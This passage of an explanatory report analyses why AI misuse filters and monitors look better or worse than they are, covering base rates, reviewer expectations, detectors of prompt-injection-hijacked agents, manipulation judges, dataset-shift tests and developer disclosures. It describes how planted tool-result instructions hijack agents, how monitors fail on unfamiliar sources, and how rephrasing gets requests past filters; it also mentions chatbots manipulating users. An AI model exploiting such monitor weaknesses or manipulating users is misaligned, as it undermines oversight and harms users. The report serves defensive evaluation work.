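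Extrapolating these averages to AI traffic is risky because the median prevalence was between about 12% and 41% in the middle half of Murad's meta-analyses, while a filter may face one harmful request in 1,000. Stricter thresholds in the studies with rarer disease could also explain the pattern, but Murad and colleagues had no way to check for them. When a person reads a scan, the threshold depends partly on that person's judgement, and Leeflang's team lists readers' expectations among the possible causes.

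### People searching for rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested the effect of expectations directly by having people look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the *low-prevalence effect*, and have since found it in searches for letters and road hazards, and in searches of mammograms and pictures of skin lesions. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40% or more among untrained people when at most 10% of images contain a target.

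Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe the usual explanation for this. Signal detection theory describes a searcher with the same two bell curves used earlier for a filter's scores. The distance between the curves measures how well the person can tell targets from non-targets, and a threshold determines when the person reports a target. Most studies find that when targets are rare, the threshold rises but the distance stays the same. People then require more evidence before reporting a target, so they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms.

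On that account, the miss rate rises from 7% to 30% when searchers raise their threshold by about 0.95 standard deviations. The same rise would cut the example filter's sensitivity from 95% to about 76%. Human searchers thus raise their threshold without being told to, as an operator does when too many of a filter's flags are wrong.

A higher threshold may not be the whole explanation, because people also give up sooner when they expect to find nothing. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, some misses happen because people press the "absent" key too quickly out of habit. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches at 10% and 50% prevalence in 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to wandering attention.

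Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough to leave the overall prevalence almost unchanged. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where half the cases were cancers. They missed a much smaller share of the cancers than the hospital's radiologists had in routine work. This is strong evidence because the cases were identical, so neither case mix nor severity can explain the gap. Researchers have also found the effect in airport security officers.

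How often each type of target appears may matter as much as overall prevalence. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of an airport-security game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that 30 of the game's 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and that players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some rare items may have been harder to see, so frequency may not explain the whole gap. But the result suggests that a reviewer who sees plenty of fraud could still miss a rare request about a pathogen.

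### Attempts to remove the effect

The low-prevalence effect has proved hard to reduce. In 2007 Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having two people search together, forcing slower answers and adding more common targets alongside the rare ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked. In that one, the group inserted short bursts in which targets were common and told people after each answer whether they were right. Misses fell, but false alarms rose, as one would expect if the bursts merely lowered people's thresholds for reporting a target.

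A milder version is to mix known targets into the ordinary work and tell the searcher the answer after each one. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, this reduced misses in a search for a letter T among Ls. But when people had two rare letters to look for, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the known targets. A company that adds known fraud cases to its reviewers' queue therefore cannot assume that the reviewers will get better at noticing weapons requests. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did no better than having two people read each scan.

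Rewards, motivation, and false feedback telling people they missed targets can also reduce the effect. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses led people to report too many cancers.

Truthful feedback seems to contribute to the low-prevalence effect. When nearly every correct answer is "nothing there", feedback teaches people to expect nothing. Caruso and colleagues review several experiments, including one on spotting road hazards, in which the effect appeared only when people received feedback.

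Without feedback, people may instead widen a category when it becomes rare, so that it includes borderline cases. This effect, known as *prevalence-induced concept change*, has appeared mainly in tasks where people classify single items. In several realistic search tasks, removing feedback stopped people from becoming stricter but did not reliably make them more lenient.

### What this does to reference labels

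People who label AI traffic could therefore err in either direction. Reading a long conversation for one harmful passage is a kind of search, while deciding whether a short request breaks a policy is closer to classification. The experiments used images, so we can only guess how large either effect is in text.

If reviewers behave like the baggage searchers, a filter will look better than it is. Suppose a strict filter catches half of all harmful requests, and half of its flags are right. Reviewers read the flags, where harm is common, and a random sample of unflagged traffic, where it is very rare. At the miss rates from 2005 they would recognise 93% of the harmful requests among the flags but only 70% of those in the sample. Even if they never mislabel a benign request, the filter's apparent sensitivity is:

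0.5 × 0.93 / (0.5 × 0.93 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 57%

With the detection rates from the airport game, 92% and 27%, the estimated sensitivity would be 77%. A developer can avoid this error by shuffling flagged and unflagged items into one queue, so that reviewers bring the same expectations to both. Reviewers will still miss some harm, but the estimate will be correct if they miss the same share of it among flagged and unflagged items.

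Reviewers also should not see the filter's result. Jaeschke and colleagues note that once doctors have seen a nodule on a CT scan, they can see it on the chest X-ray they had overlooked it on. A reviewer who knows that the filter flagged a request may likewise find harm in it.

If reviewers instead broaden what they count as harmful, the filter will look worse. In the earlier example, a labeller who wrongly marked 0.5% of benign requests as harmful made a filter with 90% sensitivity appear to catch only 15% of harmful requests. If concept change doubled that error rate to 1%, the apparent sensitivity would fall to about 9%.

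### Differences between patients and misusers

People whose requests a misuse filter blocks can reword them and try again, whereas a tumour does not change its appearance to avoid detection. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give a 40% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker may learn from each refusal, or the filter may detect the subject every time. The company may also ban the account before any attempt succeeds. The medical figures do not include this kind of adaptation, so they probably understate how far sensitivity can fall when people are trying to get past the test. The baggage experiments did not include it either, although real smugglers adapt.

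Doctors can also find some of the cases a test missed by following patients over time. Jaeschke and colleagues discuss a study of lung scans in which 150 patients with reassuring results had either no follow-up X-ray of the lung arteries or an uninterpretable one. The investigators left these patients untreated and followed them for a year, and none developed a detectable clot. Counting them as clot-free raised the share of clot-free patients who had reassuring scans from 52% to 63%. An AI company can rarely find out what a user did with an answer, so it has no comparable way to settle the cases it never checked.

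Classifiers are easier to study than people in one respect, because a fixed classifier that scores each item separately gives an item the same score whether the previous thousand were harmful or harmless. If Evans and colleagues had run their 100 mammograms through such a program, it would have missed the same cancers in the clinic as in the special session. People's expectations can still affect how they label the classifier's traffic and choose its threshold.

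## Experiments on AI classifiers

A fixed classifier scores each item separately, so researchers can change one feature of a test at a time and see which performance figures change. Five studies from 2026 did this with filters for harmful requests and with detectors for related problems, such as hijacked AI agents. They all used public datasets or items that researchers and language models wrote for testing, so they can show how much a classifier's performance changes when its inputs change, but not how common harm is in live traffic or how well it is disguised.

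### Rare attacks and hard negatives

An AI agent carries out tasks by calling tools such as email clients and payment services. An attacker can plant instructions in the text that a tool returns, and the agent may follow them. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls and flag hijacked sessions. They first checked eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors. In test sets that mixed normal cases with attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the set, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

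The main dataset was AgentDrift, which contains 12,536 synthetic sessions generated by a Llama model. Its test portion had 831 hijacked sessions, 600 ordinary ones and 225 hard negatives. The detectors trained for the experiments included a logistic regression on simple features such as which tools the agent called, a small recurrent network that reads the calls in order, and a text classifier that reads every word. Each detector's threshold was set to flag 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data. The experiments also tested Meta's AlignmentCheck with its built-in decision rule. This monitor asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request.

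The table gives precision at three attack rates, calculated with Bayes' rule from each detector's measured error rates.

| Detector | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision, half attacked | Precision, 2% attacked | Precision, 0.1% attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77% | 19% | 80% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Recurrent network | 68% | 4.5% | 94% | 24% | 1.5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 22% | 79% | 7.3% | 0.4% |
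| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87% | 31% | 74% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Text classifier | 76% | 0 of 825 | over 99% | at least 77% | at least 15% |

Although the logistic regression has an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, it raises 12 false alarms for every correct flag at a 2% attack rate. Its precision falls from 80% to 7.6% only because attacks are rarer, since the calculation keeps both error rates fixed.

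The text classifier raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-positive rate of about 0.45%. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, that rate would mean a precision of only 15%. The classifier's near-perfect score also depended on how the dataset was made.

Precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision is 11.7% if all harmless sessions are ordinary and 3.9% if all are hard negatives. The 7.6% in the table is for AgentDrift's own mix, in which 27% of harmless sessions are hard negatives.

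Abbasi and colleagues conclude that precision depends on the mix of ordinary sessions and hard negatives as much as on prevalence, which seems too strong. Going from all ordinary sessions to all hard negatives lowers precision about as much as cutting the attack rate from 2% to 0.6%. Going from a test set that is half attacks to a 2% attack rate lowers it much more, and even with the most favourable mix, eight in nine flags are wrong.

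A third problem is that the recurrent network caught only 68% of hijacked sessions in the test data, although its threshold was meant to give 80% sensitivity. With 831 attacks, the 12-point gap is far too large to be chance. Rarity can't explain it, and neither can a change in case mix, since the training and test sessions came from a random split of the same collection. The most likely explanation is that the network gave higher scores to the attacks it had trained on. Developers should therefore set the threshold using data that the classifier has not trained on.

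An earlier version of the study removed attacks from the test set until it matched each target prevalence, a practice that Brabec's team had warned against. For the logistic regression at 2% prevalence, the study found that this made the confidence interval for the area under the precision-recall curve about 2.5 times as wide as keeping every attack and reweighting the results.

These experiments don't show what precision a security team would get. Abbasi and colleagues assumed attack rates of 1% to 10%, and they based the lower end on the size of their dataset, not on measurements of real agents. The share of hard negatives in AgentDrift was also a design choice.

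### Judges without a description of the harm

A filter can also miss more because nobody has specified what it should detect. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) studied this in *Unknown Unknowns* using manipulative chatbot replies, which differ from misuse by users but pose the same statistical difficulty. They set up two small language models to produce replies with or without one of ten kinds of manipulation, such as covert advertising or emotional pressure. They used 4,000 prompts, half of which triggered manipulation, and had larger language models judge the replies.

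In one version of the test, the judge's instructions described the kind of manipulation in question, while in the other the judge had to decide only whether the reply was manipulative in some way. The table gives averages over the ten kinds, with precision calculated for a prevalence of 1%.

| Judge | Missed, with description | False alarms, with description | Precision, with description | Missed, without | False alarms, without | Precision, without |
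|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 10% | 8% | 20% | 19% | 4% |
| o3 | 22% | 10% | 7% | 52% | 3% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 15% | 6% | 2% | 66% | 1.5% |

The replies and the share of manipulation were the same in both versions, so neither rarity nor case mix can explain the changes in sensitivity. GPT-4.1 got worse at both tasks. Most of o3's extra misses seem to come from a stricter threshold. Under the two-bell-curve model, tightening its threshold until false alarms fell from 10% to 3% would raise misses from 22% to about 43%. The remaining nine percentage points would reflect a poorer ability to tell the replies apart. Claude Opus 4 instead flagged replies more readily, including two thirds of the harmless ones.

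Even when a classifier has a full description of what to detect, its precision falls if the target is rare. GPT-4.1 detected needlessly cautious replies with 99% sensitivity and 82% precision when they made up half of all replies. At a prevalence of 5%, its precision would be about 19% by Bayes' rule.

Srivastav and colleagues argue that real manipulation would be harder to detect than their test examples, which were overt and confined to a single reply. That is plausible for misses but less clear for false alarms, because each test reply had a label for only one kind of manipulation. When a judge without a description flagged a different but genuine kind, the scoring could count that as an error. The study also does not estimate how often deployed models manipulate people, so its low prevalences are assumptions.

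### An assumed base rate of 8%

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses a single prevalence and presents it as realistic. Its test data are pairs of plans for the same task, one ethical and one leading to an unethical act. A monitor is given only the steps before the first openly unethical one and must predict whether the plan leads to an unethical act.

At an assumed prevalence of 8%, GPT-5.4 had 100% precision but missed 31% of the unethical plans. Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but its precision was 35%. No monitor met the paper's fairly lenient standard of at least 70% precision and at most 25% of unethical plans missed.

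The 8% figure has weak support. The paper describes it as the rough share of malicious queries in real deployments and cites ToxicChat and WildChat, but gives no calculation. It is close to the 7.1% of ToxicChat's queries that Lin's team found toxic, but that label also covers language that is only offensive. A footnote calls the figure a proxy, since the share of malicious user queries is not the rate at which AI models misbehave.

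Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B, without its reasoning mode, has 89% precision at a base rate of 8%. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 9% at a base rate of one in 1,000, and Gemma3-27B's would be 0.6%. Even GPT-5.4's perfect precision is uncertain, because a monitor that raised no false alarms on 1,000 ethical plans could still have a false-positive rate of 0.3%. With that rate and GPT-5.4's sensitivity, precision would be about 19% at a base rate of one in 1,000.

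The main results report F1 on a test set that is half unethical. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B without reasoning, scored 0.667 in all five subject areas, the same score a monitor would get by flagging everything. This was higher than gpt-oss-120B's average of 0.455. At the assumed 8% prevalence, however, gpt-oss-120B would have 90% precision, while a monitor that flags everything would have 8%.

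*PreAct-Bench* also tests how sensitivity changes at constant prevalence. On academic tasks, Qwen3-8B's F1 score was 0.849 when it was given every step before the openly unethical one, and 0.184 when it was given only the first 40% of those steps. Half the plans were unethical in both cases, so those scores imply a sensitivity of at least 74% in the first case and at most about 20% in the second. The plans were also the same, so the whole loss came from giving the monitor less evidence. However, a language model wrote the plans, and nobody knows how much evidence a real agent's early steps would contain.

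### Recalibrating on different benign prompts

A threshold chosen to give a certain false-positive rate depends on the sample of benign traffic used to set it. Karne set the thresholds of seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 prompts from WildChat, then ran the monitors on prompts from LMSYS-Chat, another public collection of chatbot conversations. At the same thresholds, they flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the new prompts.

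If a developer accepted those extra false alarms, precision would fall by half or more, even with no change in the harmful traffic. The developer could instead raise the thresholds until each monitor flags only 1% of LMSYS-Chat. The table shows how the monitors then performed on the 344 softly worded harmful requests mentioned earlier.

| Monitor | Missed, threshold set on WildChat | Missed, threshold set on LMSYS-Chat |
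|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 162 | 270 |
| WildGuard | 177 | 258 |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 330 |
| Attention probe | 259 | 328 |
| Latent Guard | 261 | 283 |
| Linear probe | 270 | 326 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 330 |

On these requests, gpt-oss-safeguard's sensitivity fell from 53% to 22%. The harmful requests and the 1% target false-positive rate stayed the same, so the loss came entirely from the different benign prompts, which changed the threshold. The count of 162 is a little uncertain, because 17% to 25% of this monitor's verdicts changed across repeated runs, and another count in the same paper gives 153. But a difference of 9 is far too small to explain a rise of more than 100.

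The ranking also changed. Latent Guard, which compares the model's internal activations with those for known harmful prompts, moved from fifth place to third because its misses rose only slightly. A developer choosing a monitor at a "1% false-positive rate" could therefore pick a different one depending on which public collection supplied the benign prompts.

It isn't clear which collection is the better guide. About 79% of the LMSYS-Chat prompts are in English, compared with 46% for WildChat. Placeholders for removed personal data appear in 28% of the LMSYS-Chat prompts and may have affected the scores. Karne also left out long prompts and conversations already marked as toxic, so both samples probably contain fewer hard negatives than live traffic. A threshold that meets the 1% target on either sample could easily miss it on live traffic.

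### Catching what the model already refuses

A misuse classifier usually protects a model that refuses many harmful requests by itself. Harm gets through only when the model answers and the filter also fails to flag the request:

harmful answers that get through = harmful requests × share the model answers × share of those that the filter misses

The last factor depends on the filter's sensitivity to harmful requests the model would answer. Ordinary sensitivity covers all harmful requests, including those the model would have refused anyway, so it can make the filter look more protective than it is.

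Karne took 647 harmful requests from public test sets and sampled eight replies to each from Gemma-4-31B, an open model. He counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. When the requests used plain, direct wording, the model answered 71 and refused 576.

| Monitor | Caught, all 647 | Caught, 576 refused | Caught, 71 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 83% | 35% |
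| gpt-oss-safeguard | 74% | 78% | 39% |
| Qwen3Guard | 89% | 91% | 69% |
| WildGuard | 88% | 89% | 73% |

Llama Guard 3 caught about 500 of these requests, but the model would have answered only about 25 of them. The classifier would therefore cut harmful answers from 71 to 46, a reduction of 35%. Someone who knew only its overall sensitivity would expect a reduction of 77%.

The gap was often larger for softly worded requests, of which the model answered 340. Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of those the model refused and 4% of those it answered. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 63% and 55%, a much smaller gap. Lowering the thresholds narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Even when the four monitors in the table flagged up to 10% of benign prompts, they missed, on average, more than a third of the 344 softly worded requests.

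These results are an effect of case mix. Harmful requests that the model answers are harder for the monitors to detect than those it refuses, and a test set made mostly of refused requests gives the answered ones too little weight. The rarity of harmful requests does not affect these results, because sensitivity is calculated only from harmful items.

Flagging a request that the model would refuse can help a company that can act against accounts. The flag may identify someone who will try again with different wording, and a model that refused eight times might answer the ninth. Karne's claim that such flags add nothing therefore goes too far for these companies, but it is right about the immediate protection that a filter gives, and developers could report sensitivity on answered requests with little extra work.

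The size of the gap won't carry over to another product, because it depends on what the protected model refuses, and that varies between models. The requests were single messages in English from public test sets, so the results can't show what share of real harmful requests falls in the harder group.

### Adding hard negatives to the training data

Hard negatives are useful in a test set because they show where false alarms will occur. Developers also train on them to reduce those false alarms, but Karne found that this can seriously lower sensitivity.

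He retrained Qwen3Guard on several mixtures of data and, after each run, reset its threshold so that it flagged 1% of WildChat. In some runs, he added 1,350 hard negatives from OR-Bench, a public collection. The table gives the monitor's sensitivity on 105 softly worded requests that the model answered, its average sensitivity on 24 other test sets, and its false-positive rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

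| Training data | Sensitivity, 105 answered requests | Sensitivity, 24 other sets | False-positive rate, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 44% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary benign prompts | 42% | 46% | 13.7% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 4% | 33% | 9.6% |
| Harmful and benign requests, each in several wordings | 89% | 55% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | 44% | 8.3% |

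In the first comparison, adding the hard negatives lowered the false-positive rate on XSTest by about four percentage points but left nearly all the softly worded requests undetected. When the training data already had varied wording in both classes, sensitivity on the 105 requests held up, but the improvement on the 24 other sets disappeared.

According to Karne, the monitor learned to treat indirect language as a sign of safety because OR-Bench prompts use indirect language and all have the label "safe". Harmful requests in the same style then scored lower. The results fit this explanation well. When he instead added harmless requests that contained alarming words and were phrased in several ways, along with a penalty for changing the scores of benign items, the false-positive rate on XSTest fell to 4.8% and sensitivity on the 105 requests stayed at 88%.

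This result comes from one collection of hard negatives, so it doesn't show that developers should avoid them. But a developer who retrains a filter to reduce false alarms and then checks only the false alarms could miss a large loss of sensitivity. Prevalence doesn't affect either error rate here. The training examples changed how the monitor scored particular kinds of item.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

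Researchers often combine several public datasets, train a classifier on part of the collection and test it on the rest. The test items are new to the classifier but come from the same sources as the training items, so it can do well by recognising the source. For example, if every email in the collection is benign and every password-stealing prompt is harmful, the classifier only needs to tell emails from prompts.

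*Leave-one-dataset-out testing* removes this advantage. The researcher trains the classifier on all the datasets but one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this method to probes that detect malicious prompts. It used 18 datasets with about 105,000 items, 47% of them malicious, and merged two similar datasets for this test.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.997 on ordinary held-out test items and 0.912 when the test dataset was not used in training. On three other models, the AUC was at least 0.998 in ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the combined data, and between 0.829 and 0.920 in leave-one-dataset-out tests. AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, so rarity did not cause the drop. Part of the drop may occur because the leave-one-dataset-out AUC ranks items from 17 separately trained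 classifiers on one scale, and a score of 0.7 from one classifier need not mean the same as 0.7 from another.

Accuracy on individual datasets avoids that problem. Six of the datasets had an official test portion, so two accuracy figures could be compared for each, although the two figures come from different samples.

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, dataset left out |
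|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Enron (company emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |

Mosscap contains only attacks, so accuracy on this dataset is the probe's sensitivity. The probe missed one attack in 200 when it had trained on other Mosscap items and one in five when it had not. On Enron, which contains only benign emails, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

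Rarity and unfamiliar sources would both lower the precision of a filter with the probe's error rates on Mosscap and Enron. With the ordinary error rates, the rarity of attacks would reduce precision from 99% on a half-malicious test set to 11% when one item in 1,000 is malicious. With the error rates for unfamiliar sources, precision at one in 1,000 would be only 0.5%. The change of source would also affect the share of attacks missed, but rarity would not.

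The probe had near-perfect scores on familiar sources, but its detection rate on unfamiliar datasets varied widely. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the probe caught 91% of those in AdvBench and only 43% of those in HarmBench.

The best threshold also varied, from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another, so a threshold tuned on one source could be badly wrong for another. With strict thresholds, classifiers missed especially many attacks on unfamiliar data. Lowering the false-positive rate from 3% to 0.4% reduced detection of jailbreaks from 56% to 20% and of password extraction from 54% to 12%.

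Recognising which dataset an item came from probably explains part of the gap. A separate classifier identified the correct dataset, out of 18, 96.6% of the time. But Fomin avoids calling this the cause. Removing the 14 features that seemed to depend most on particular datasets changed the area under the ROC curve by only 0.1 percentage points, and none of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

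Leave-one-dataset-out testing can still overestimate accuracy when a similar dataset remains in the training data. When Fomin removed AdvBench and HarmBench together, average accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. The test can also underestimate accuracy for a developer whose training data already resemble live traffic. Because the datasets are fixed, it doesn't measure how well attackers would do if they adapted to the classifier.

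### Moving detectors to a new benchmark

In a harsher version of this test, Abbasi and colleagues trained their detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, a collection of recorded agent runs with different tasks and attacks. All of the trained detectors did about as well as chance, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.47 and 0.52. The text classifier had scored 0.999 on AgentDrift, but at its original threshold it flagged none of the AgentDojo sessions, so its sensitivity fell from 76% to zero.

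When the team trained the same kind of text classifier on AgentDojo, it scored 0.996, so the new sessions were not inherently hard to classify. Both datasets contained patterns that a classifier can learn without learning anything about hijacking. In AgentDrift's training data, the string "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary sessions and under 5% of hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and none of the ordinary ones.

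AlignmentCheck, which the team had not trained on either dataset, scored 0.93 on AgentDojo. This is encouraging, although Meta had evaluated it on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind. Its false-positive rate was still unpredictable. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of benign AgentDojo sessions and 31% of benign AgentDrift sessions. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5% on AgentDrift, and a security team could not use either figure to predict precision on its own agents.

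Even a change in tools can invalidate a threshold. Hiding the names of all the tools in AgentDrift's test sessions, to simulate every tool being new, raised the recurrent network's false-positive rate from 4.5% to 74%. Randomly hiding some tool names during training largely prevented this increase.

After moving the detectors to a subject area with unfamiliar tools, the team also tried using 200 unlabelled sessions to reset each threshold so that it produced the original share of alerts. This lowered the logistic regression's false-positive rate from 50–72% to 22–31%. But in a later analysis with a 2% attack rate, the recurrent network caught only 12–27% of attacks after the reset, even though the number of alerts looked normal again.

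### A selective detector and one that flags nearly everything

Fomin also ran two released prompt-injection detectors, ProtectAI Guard v2 and Deepset v2, on his collection. He did not retrain them, so this was not a leave-one-dataset-out test, and his collection may include data their developers had used.

| | ProtectAI | Deepset |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 0% | 99.8% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 73.6% | 96.6% |
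| Instructions hidden in documents or tool results caught | 8.0% | over 99.9% |
| Attempts to extract a password caught | 100% | 100% |
| Benign items flagged | 4.2% | 82.4% |

Deepset had excellent sensitivity but flagged more than four in five benign items. An F1 score on an enriched set can hide this. If hidden instructions made up half the test set, Deepset's F1 would be about 0.71 and ProtectAI's about 0.14. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, however, both would have precision below 0.2%, with ProtectAI's slightly higher, so neither would be much better at finding hidden instructions than choosing items at random.

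ProtectAI's overall sensitivity could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on which kinds of attack a tester included. It scored zero on harmful requests partly because it is meant to detect prompt injections, and a direct request for harmful help need not contain one. A company that bought it to detect jailbreaks might be fairly satisfied, but one that used it as a general misuse classifier would let every such request through.

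## What developers report from live traffic

Live traffic has the real mix of requests, which the experiments lacked, but nobody knows the true label of most items. Developers therefore score their filters against the labels they can get, often another model's output or a reviewer's decision on a flagged item. A published figure is hard to use unless the reader knows its denominator, who or what labeled the items, and whether the developer had any way to find harmful items the filter missed.

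### How common harmful requests are

Published estimates of prevalence differ more than a hundredfold, mostly because they measure different things. Lin and colleagues found that 7.1% of queries to a public chatbot demo were toxic, while Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of user prompts to OpenAI. In both cases people labelled items that no misuse filter had flagged, so the estimates could include misuse that a filter would miss. With the example filter from earlier (95% sensitivity, 2% false-positive rate), precision would be 78% at the first prevalence and 1.9% at the second. The estimates date from 2022 and 2023, when models could do far less for an attacker, and neither is much use for estimating how common requests for help with weapons are.

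A much larger and more recent count concerns harm to users, not misuse by them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) screened 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai in *Who's in Charge?* for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads users to a distorted picture of reality, value judgements that are not really theirs, or actions that go against their values. Automated classifiers labelled each conversation. According to the newsletter theslowai, the conversations date from one week in December 2025, and the classifiers agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time.

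Like accuracy, that agreement figure is not very informative when severe cases are rare. The reliability of the resulting prevalence estimate depends on which conversations people labelled and whether the disagreements were mostly misses or mostly false alarms.

Even a sound rate can be hard to apply to another platform. The Decoder reports a projection for ChatGPT, which had over 800 million weekly users. Each day, about 76,000 conversations would have severe potential for distorting someone's sense of reality, and 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. The first number is equivalent to one such conversation a week for every 1,500 users. Because that is a rate per user, it can't be used as the base rate in Bayes' rule for a filter that scores conversations. The projection also assumes that ChatGPT's users behave like Claude's.

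Disempowerment potential was most common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, and theslowai puts the risk in personal domains at roughly eight times that of any technical task. If misuse varied as much, the example filter, unchanged, could have a precision of 4.5% on a coding product and 28% on a companion app. The rate of disempowerment potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, so a year-old prevalence figure may be wrong. Anthropic doesn't know why the rate rose, and suggests changes in who uses Claude as one possibility.

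Enforcement counts are easier to find than prevalence estimates but are a poor substitute. For July to December 2025, Anthropic lists 5,005 pieces of content that it detected and reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US reporting hub for child-abuse material. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, an organisation that builds free safety tools, warns that hotline figures reflect detection and reporting rates, not the true volume of abuse. A better filter would raise the count even if the amount of abuse stayed the same.

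Anthropic also lists about 52,000 appeals against bans in those six months, of which it upheld about 1,700, or 3.3%. This rate covers only users who appealed, and many wrongly banned users may not have done so. Anthropic also decided for itself which appeals were justified. The rate therefore doesn't measure the share of bans that were wrong. Appeals also don't reveal misuse that the classifiers missed, since those users weren't banned.

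### The contractor screen in Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed in August that the company's filters against biological weapons did not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges there. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging for review, so nobody could have counted misses at the time. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human turn for harmful biological content, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

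The share of transcripts flagged can't be calculated by dividing the number of flagged transcripts by the 133 million exchanges, because one transcript can contain many exchanges. If transcripts averaged ten exchanges each, there would be 13.3 million of them, and the flagged share would be about one in 11,000 instead of the one in 111,000 that the division gives. The two counts may also cover different people. Of the flagged transcripts, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams on the same infrastructure, and the 133 million may include only contractors' exchanges.

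Excluding staff leaves 440 transcripts, 378 from deliberate red-teaming and 62 from other use. Those 62 are one per 2.1 million exchanges, or one per roughly 215,000 transcripts if transcripts averaged ten exchanges. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be used for good or harm.

None of these rates measures how common bioweapons requests are among ordinary users. The contractors were paid in part to write harmful requests, which is why red-teaming fills so much of the list, whereas ordinary users choose what to ask. The filters were also off for the contractors. An attacker on the public service would meet them and might rephrase a request or give up, which would change the traffic.

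The red-teaming label deserves more suspicion than the 62 leftovers. Anthropic acknowledges that, before April 2026, a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. A harmful request from such a person would look like part of the job. Staff read only a random sample of 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. They found nothing concerning, but at the usual 95% level, that result is compatible with up to about 34 concerning transcripts among the 378.

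The published numbers don't show how many harmful transcripts Sonnet 5 missed. The reading The Next Web describes covered 92 transcripts, apparently all flagged, so only Sonnet 5 assessed the unflagged ones. The numbers would be the same whether it caught 90% of the harmful transcripts, which would make the true total slightly higher than the flagged total, or 20%, which would make it five times as high. The finding of no clear misuse is decent evidence against blatant, repeated attempts, but much weaker evidence against a few careful ones.

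### OpenAI's classifier for child-abuse images

The clearest public example of a developer separating test results from live ones is OpenAI's (2026) model card for an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The card has separate sections on the offline evaluation, the online evaluation, and how to understand the online precision. ROOST describes it as the first model card for any CSAM classifier.

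The two evaluations can measure different things. For the offline one, OpenAI had access through NCMEC to restricted data from past cases. Each image is already labeled, so the evaluation can count the abusive images that the classifier misses. The online evaluation uses images that users upload, where abuse is much rarer and most images have no label. It can measure how many flags are correct and compare classifiers, but it normally doesn't count abusive images that no tool flags.

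ROOST notes that the card explains why precision can differ greatly between a held-out test set and real traffic. Most of the difference is probably because abuse is rarer among real uploads. The benign images probably differ too, since a test set is unlikely to match the proportions of medical pictures and holiday photographs of children that users upload.

#### What "48% fewer flags" means

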